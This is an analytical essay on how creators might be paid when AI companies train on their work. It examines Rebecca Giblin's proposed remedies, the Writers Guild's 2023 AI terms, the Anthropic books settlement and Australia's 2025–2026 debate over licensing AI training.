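In *AI companies want copyright exemptions*, Graeme Austin, a law professor in New Zealand, points out that if the law treats training as fair, copyright owners can neither object nor get paid, so they help fund AI companies against their will. He recognises that a licensing market is expensive to build, because someone must obtain licences from both authors and publishers, design different products for different AI firms and monitor what happens. But nobody will invest in this without something to sell, so copyright owners must have the right to object or be paid before anyone will build the institutions that might share the money properly.

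This is a good reply to anyone who treats the first few deals as proof that licensing fails creators, and the *Bartz* case supports it. Anthropic needed no licence to scan and train on books it had bought, so authors get nothing for that use beyond the price of the copy. They are getting paid for the piracy, because copyright still gave them a claim there. The HarperCollins authors who accepted $2,500 are also better off than they would have been under a rule that let the AI company train for free.

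It is harder to say whether the split will improve as the market grows. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* reports rapid growth and predicts that all the major academic publishers will take part. But academic authors seem to have had the least say. Radsch and the literary agents fear that early terms will be hard to change later.

Authors may be able to license their work without going through a publisher. Created by Humans, a start-up endorsed by the Authors Guild, lets them offer training licences directly to AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 100 authors had joined by January 2025. But attracting buyers is difficult. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School, quoted in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), said that training licences were still largely limited to prominent news sources and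 companies such as Getty Images that can supply a lot of material at once.

### What the payments show about the four steps

For many trade books, the author initially holds the right to license the work for AI training. HarperCollins and Black Inc both asked authors for permission. Journalists and academics often don't hold this right, since their employers or publishers may already own the copyright.

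The evidence on the second step is mixed. Black Inc tried to obtain a broad right by contract, while HarperCollins, a much larger company, settled for a limited permission. Both cases involved existing books. The terms publishers now put in contracts for new books matter more, but the contracts Yuvaraj and Giblin studied are too old to show them.

The third step is well supported, since most of the known licence fees go to publishers and other companies with large catalogues. But that alone doesn't show capture, because HarperCollins passed half on to authors, and a publisher that finds a buyer and prepares the files has earned some of the money.

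None of the cases tests the fourth step, that creators' total pay need not rise. The payments from HarperCollins and from Anthropic's settlement were both for books already in print, whose authors had agreed their advances years before. A publisher can't reduce an old advance, so the AI money is a real gain for those authors, but the publisher could offer them less for their next book. Finding out whether publishers are doing that would require comparing the advances and royalties of similar authors before and after AI licensing began, and publishers rarely disclose those figures.

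## What would Giblin do instead of adding more copyright?

Giblin wants to change the terms on which creators deal with the companies that pay them. In her December 2022 interview with Grohmann, she gave three aims: build creators' countervailing power (bargaining strength that offsets a powerful buyer's), regulate buyers' power directly, and help new companies enter the market. She also wants governments to enforce and reform competition law, but she doubts this will be enough because she thinks the law's usual remedies don't suit the problem of powerful buyers.

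Doctorow and Giblin devote the second half of *Chokepoint Capitalism* to remedies, with chapters on collective action, transparency rights, time limits on copyright contracts and minimum wages for creative work, among others. Some of these are copyright reforms. A right to take back a copyright, or a right to payment that no contract can remove, changes who benefits from copyright but leaves copyright in place. Giblin did not design any of them for AI, so their use against AI companies is mostly inference.

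### Bargaining together

One of Giblin's favourite parts of the book tells how 7,000 Hollywood screenwriters fired their agents in a single week in 2019. An agent is supposed to get the client the best price. But the biggest agencies collected packaging fees from studios for assembling a show's talent, and some had affiliates that produced shows. An agency could therefore profit from a show whose writers were badly paid. The writers' union, the Writers Guild of America, told its members to leave any agency that would not end these conflicts of interest. The writers held out for 22 months, until the big agencies agreed. Giblin told Grohmann that even very successful writers such as Shonda Rhimes, who did not need the change, took part.

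Studios usually own the copyright in American screenwriters' scripts. The writers won anyway, which is good evidence for Giblin's view that bargaining power matters more than rights.

In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the same union, the Writers Guild, won terms on AI from the studios. Under the agreement, a studio may not generate a draft with AI, hand it to a writer and use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. It has to disclose that the draft came from AI, and it can't require writers to use AI software. On training, the union only reserved the right to argue that using its members' scripts breaks the agreement or the law.

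The agreement therefore protected future work but left payment for past training unresolved. These problems need separate solutions, since compensating writers for scripts that a developer copied years ago doesn't get them their next job, and rules about AI drafts don't compensate them for the copying. The protection for future work is also partial, because the AI terms bind only the studios that signed and don't oblige them to commission anything. The agreement expired on 1 May 2026, so the union had to bargain over AI again less than three years after winning the terms.

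Most creators could not legally do what the screenwriters did. American labour law treats screenwriters as employees, so their union can bargain without breaking antitrust law. Novelists and illustrators are usually independent businesses, so if a thousand of them agreed on a minimum price for a training licence, they would risk being sued for price-fixing. Doctorow and Giblin complain in the book about antitrust thinking that punishes independent creators for acting together.

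Lawmakers can fix some of this without changing copyright law. Since 2021, Australia's competition regulator has let businesses with a turnover below A$10 million bargain as a group, which covers almost every author. But the other side can refuse to negotiate, and the exemption does not cover collective boycotts, the tactic the screenwriters used.

### Payments that a contract cannot remove

Giblin's example of direct regulation is the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. It entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate pay when they license or transfer their exclusive rights. The company exploiting the work must tell them at least once a year what it has earned from it. They can claim more if the agreed pay turns out to be disproportionately low. A contract cannot waive the right to this information or the right to extra pay.

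Applied to AI, the reporting rule would require a publisher that licensed its catalogue for training to tell its authors about the money. Such a rule would have helped the American academics whose publishers sold access to their books without asking them. It might also produce some of the figures needed to find out whether publishers are cutting advances as AI income grows.

But these rules divide a publisher's income, so they don't help authors if the AI company never pays the publisher. The company may not have to pay, because the same directive lets companies copy works for commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

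A statutory licence lets anyone use a work in a specified way without permission, at a price fixed under the law. That price usually becomes a ceiling, because no buyer will pay more when the official rate is available. Giblin told Grohmann that such licences should instead set a floor, as a kind of minimum wage for creative work. She was discussing music, but an AI version could require developers to pay creators at least a fixed amount and let those with more bargaining power negotiate for more.

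Intermediaries could still offset the payment. If an author has no other offer, the publisher can cut the advance by the amount the law guarantees, even if a separate organisation pays the author directly.

This is a strong objection for new books by authors with little bargaining power. It is much weaker for books already in print, because the publisher has already paid the advances. It is also weaker for poets and others who get a tiny advance or none, because the publisher has little to cut. For everyone else, the obvious answer is to set a minimum for the rest of their pay too. The Screen Actors Guild sets a minimum and punishes members who work for less. Guaranteed payments are therefore likely to work best for creators who can also bargain together.

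### Taking rights back

Giblin has developed one remedy, reversion rights, in much more detail than the others. These rights let creators reclaim copyright they have transferred. In 2025 she and Yuvaraj published a book about them, *Copyright Reversion*. Its final chapter, *Best-Practice Principles for Copyright Reversion Mechanisms* (Yuvaraj and Giblin, 2025), distinguishes reversion rights that depend on time from those that depend on use.

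A time-based right lets the creator end the deal after a fixed period. Recording artists who signed in the 1970s often accepted a royalty of 4 per cent. By the 1990s the market rate was about 12 per cent, and now it is at least 25. An old album that brings in $100,000 a year would earn the artist $4,000 at 4 per cent and $25,000 at 25 per cent. If those artists could have left after ten or twenty years, their labels would have had to offer better terms to keep them, and many would not have needed to leave. American law already lets creators end most transfers, but only after 35 years. In 2021 a British parliamentary committee proposed 20 years for recordings, which is about when labels typically write off bad debts.

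A use-based right lets creators reclaim rights the company isn't using. French authors can recover digital rights while the publisher keeps the print rights, and authors in Spain and Lithuania can recover the rights for languages in which their book has not appeared. Yuvaraj and Giblin criticize the EU's version, which Giblin had held up as a model in 2022, because it appears to let a company keep every right as long as it uses one of them. They suspect this comes from writing one rule for every industry, since the industry that argues for the weakest rule tends to get it. A twenty-year limit, for example, might suit recordings but would be of almost no use to a journalist.

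They prefer industry-specific rules that creators and companies negotiate and regularly update. In France, authors and publishers agreed in 2014 on what a publisher must do to keep a book properly available. The agreement binds the whole industry, and the two sides must consider revising it every five years. This would also be a sensible way to handle AI terms, but only where creators' organisations are strong enough to negotiate.

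The chapter also addresses generative AI directly, though briefly. Giblin and her co-author write that it is "massively reducing the costs of making derivatives and translations", which makes it more wasteful for publishers to hold rights they don't use. An author who recovered the German rights to an old novel might now be able to afford a translation. That could help the author, but the savings come partly at the expense of translators, who are also creators.

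The chapter's remarks on AI do not cover training. Reversion could still affect it, because an author who recovers the whole copyright can usually decide whether to license the book to an AI company. Authors who had recovered their rights before the Anthropic settlement got the full award instead of half. But a twenty-year time limit is very long by the standards of AI, and an author who gets a book back cannot remove it from a model already trained on it.

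A use-based right would work faster, but if publishers lost the training right by leaving it unused, some might sell training licences just to keep it, including for books whose authors would have refused.

Reversion also does not stop AI from replacing creative work. An illustrator could recover the rights to every drawing she ever sold and still lose her next commission to an image generator trained on other people's drawings. Yuvaraj and Giblin offer reversion as a way to share the value of existing works, and it should be judged on that basis. An agreement like the Writers Guild's is more useful against the loss of work. Doctorow and Giblin also include job guarantees among the book's remedies, which would help people whose old work is worth nothing.

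### Removing digital locks

Giblin's third aim is to help new companies enter the market, which is why she is interested in digital locks. Apple once dominated music downloads because customers could not easily move their locked songs elsewhere. The record labels escaped that dominance by licensing unlocked music to Amazon. She told Grohmann that book publishers failed to learn from this and insisted on locks, which tied their readers to Amazon's Kindle. She wants people to have a legal right to remove a lock unless they are doing it to infringe copyright. Readers could then take their ebooks to a new shop, perhaps one owned by authors.

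This would do little about AI training directly, and in the United States it could help AI companies. If American courts decide that training is fair use, a developer that bought an ebook and unlocked it for training would not be infringing copyright, so it could claim the same right as a reader. Giblin's condition works well for someone changing ebook shops, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether they wanted AI developers to have that right.

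### The choice in Australia

Australia, Giblin's own country, is now deciding how AI companies should pay for training, but it offers creators few of the protections she favours. In 2020 she and Yuvaraj wrote on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that Australian creators, unlike American and Canadian ones, have no statutory right to get their copyright back, so they depend on their contracts. But Australia has no broad fair use defence, so AI companies generally need permission to train there.

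In October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, although Mallesons' *Creators first* questioned how unconditional that policy would be. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national AI framework, with legislation to follow in early 2027. He said artists must control whether AI companies use their work, and at what price. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, the government was considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing.

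A law requiring the copyright owner's permission would not give the control Albanese promised to artists who have signed away their copyright. To keep that promise, Parliament would have to give the right to creators themselves and stop contracts like Black Inc's from taking it. Some cultural work would still miss out because, as Morrow (2026) points out in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, much First Nations knowledge is outside copyright altogether.

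Giblin has made no known comment on the Australian licensing proposals. The proposals can be compared against her three aims, but the conclusions are inferences, not her stated views.

A compulsory statutory licence would regulate buyers directly, by making them pay. Thomson Geer, an Australian law firm, notes that it would remove the owner's power to refuse but might help those who can't negotiate for themselves. By Giblin's standard, much depends on whether the licence sets a minimum or a maximum price, and whether the money goes to the creator or the rights holder. The licence would also deny an imitated author the veto that Giblin favoured in 2020.

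Under extended collective licensing, an organisation negotiates for a whole class of creators, including those who never joined it. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supports this because it would give smaller copyright holders better access to licensing. It has an obvious interest, but the argument is sound. An illustrator whom no AI company would bother to contact could get paid, and a small developer could buy one licence instead of negotiating thousands.

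This is probably the best of the government's options for countervailing power and for new entrants. Its weakness is in distributing the money. Giblin told Grohmann that collecting societies' databases are so poor that some can't identify Beyoncé to pay her. An illustrator who never joined would be much harder to find. The organisation would also need rules that give creators a share their publishers can't take.

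Confidential documents that Senator David Pocock tabled in September showed a less attractive version. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that one option would let AI companies train on any unprotected Australian material once they had made deals with enough rights companies. The other resembled extended collective licensing. Under both, creators who objected would have to protect their work digitally.

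The first option does badly on all three aims. AI companies would fill their quota with the largest catalogues and then have little reason to pay anyone else. A musician outside the big labels would lose the power to refuse by default and might get nothing in return. The option would also favour AI companies that can afford large deals.

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, proposed combining a permit for AI training with a fund to support creators, and its chief executive set out the plan in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026). A fund could pay creators whether or not they still owned their copyright, which is an advantage over ordinary licensing. But it would give them no bargaining power, and they would depend on whoever set the fund's rules.

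Rights holders strongly oppose this kind of scheme. In a joint letter on 19 October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations argued that letting companies pay into a pool instead of seeking permission would lower the price of licences and destroy a growing voluntary market. They are right that it would weaken the seller's position. But they represent copyright owners, and higher prices help creators only if the owners share the extra money with them.

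The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, the union for Australian journalists and performers, has sought an equitable remuneration right, which would entitle creators to payment for the use of their work. Parliament could make this right impossible to sign away. It fits Giblin's second aim well because it would help creators who have only one offer and must accept the contract. The union would also need to defend its members' other pay, or buyers could offset the new payments by cutting that pay.

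Academics at the University of New South Wales proposed Copyright Plus in October 2026. It combines transparency, an opt-out, fair remuneration and stronger enforcement, according to Bledsoe (2026), in *WTF now?! #59*. Kathy Bowrey, one of the academics, starts from a point Giblin has made for years, that the person who created a work often doesn't hold the copyright. Copyright Plus seems closer to Giblin's diagnosis than the other Australian proposals. Transparency would strengthen creators in negotiations, and remuneration would regulate buyers if it reached creators directly. The opt-out is the weak part because creators would have to act to keep their work out of training.

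Parliament's joint committee on AI left most of these choices open. In recommendation 31 of its final report, on 24 November, it asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for rights holders and creators to get paid, but did not say how. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead if it is paid for, while the class action that Shine Lawyers is investigating would rest on the claim that training needed consent.

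The constitution may also limit the options. Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer, has warned that letting AI companies scrape copyrighted material could amount to an acquisition of property, for which the government must provide just terms. Publishers might try the same argument against a reversion law that took away rights they hold under existing contracts.

A harder problem is that AI companies can train their models abroad. Bell (2026) asks how Australia would enforce its rules against foreign developers, which build many of the leading models. The committee's recommendation covers only models trained in Australia, so a developer that dislikes the price can train in another country and still sell the model to Australians. That gives developers a great deal of power over the terms. A payment tied to what AI companies sell in Australia would be harder to avoid. In 2024 a Senate committee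 came close to proposing this in Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, which urged the government to consult on paying creators for commercial AI outputs based on their work.
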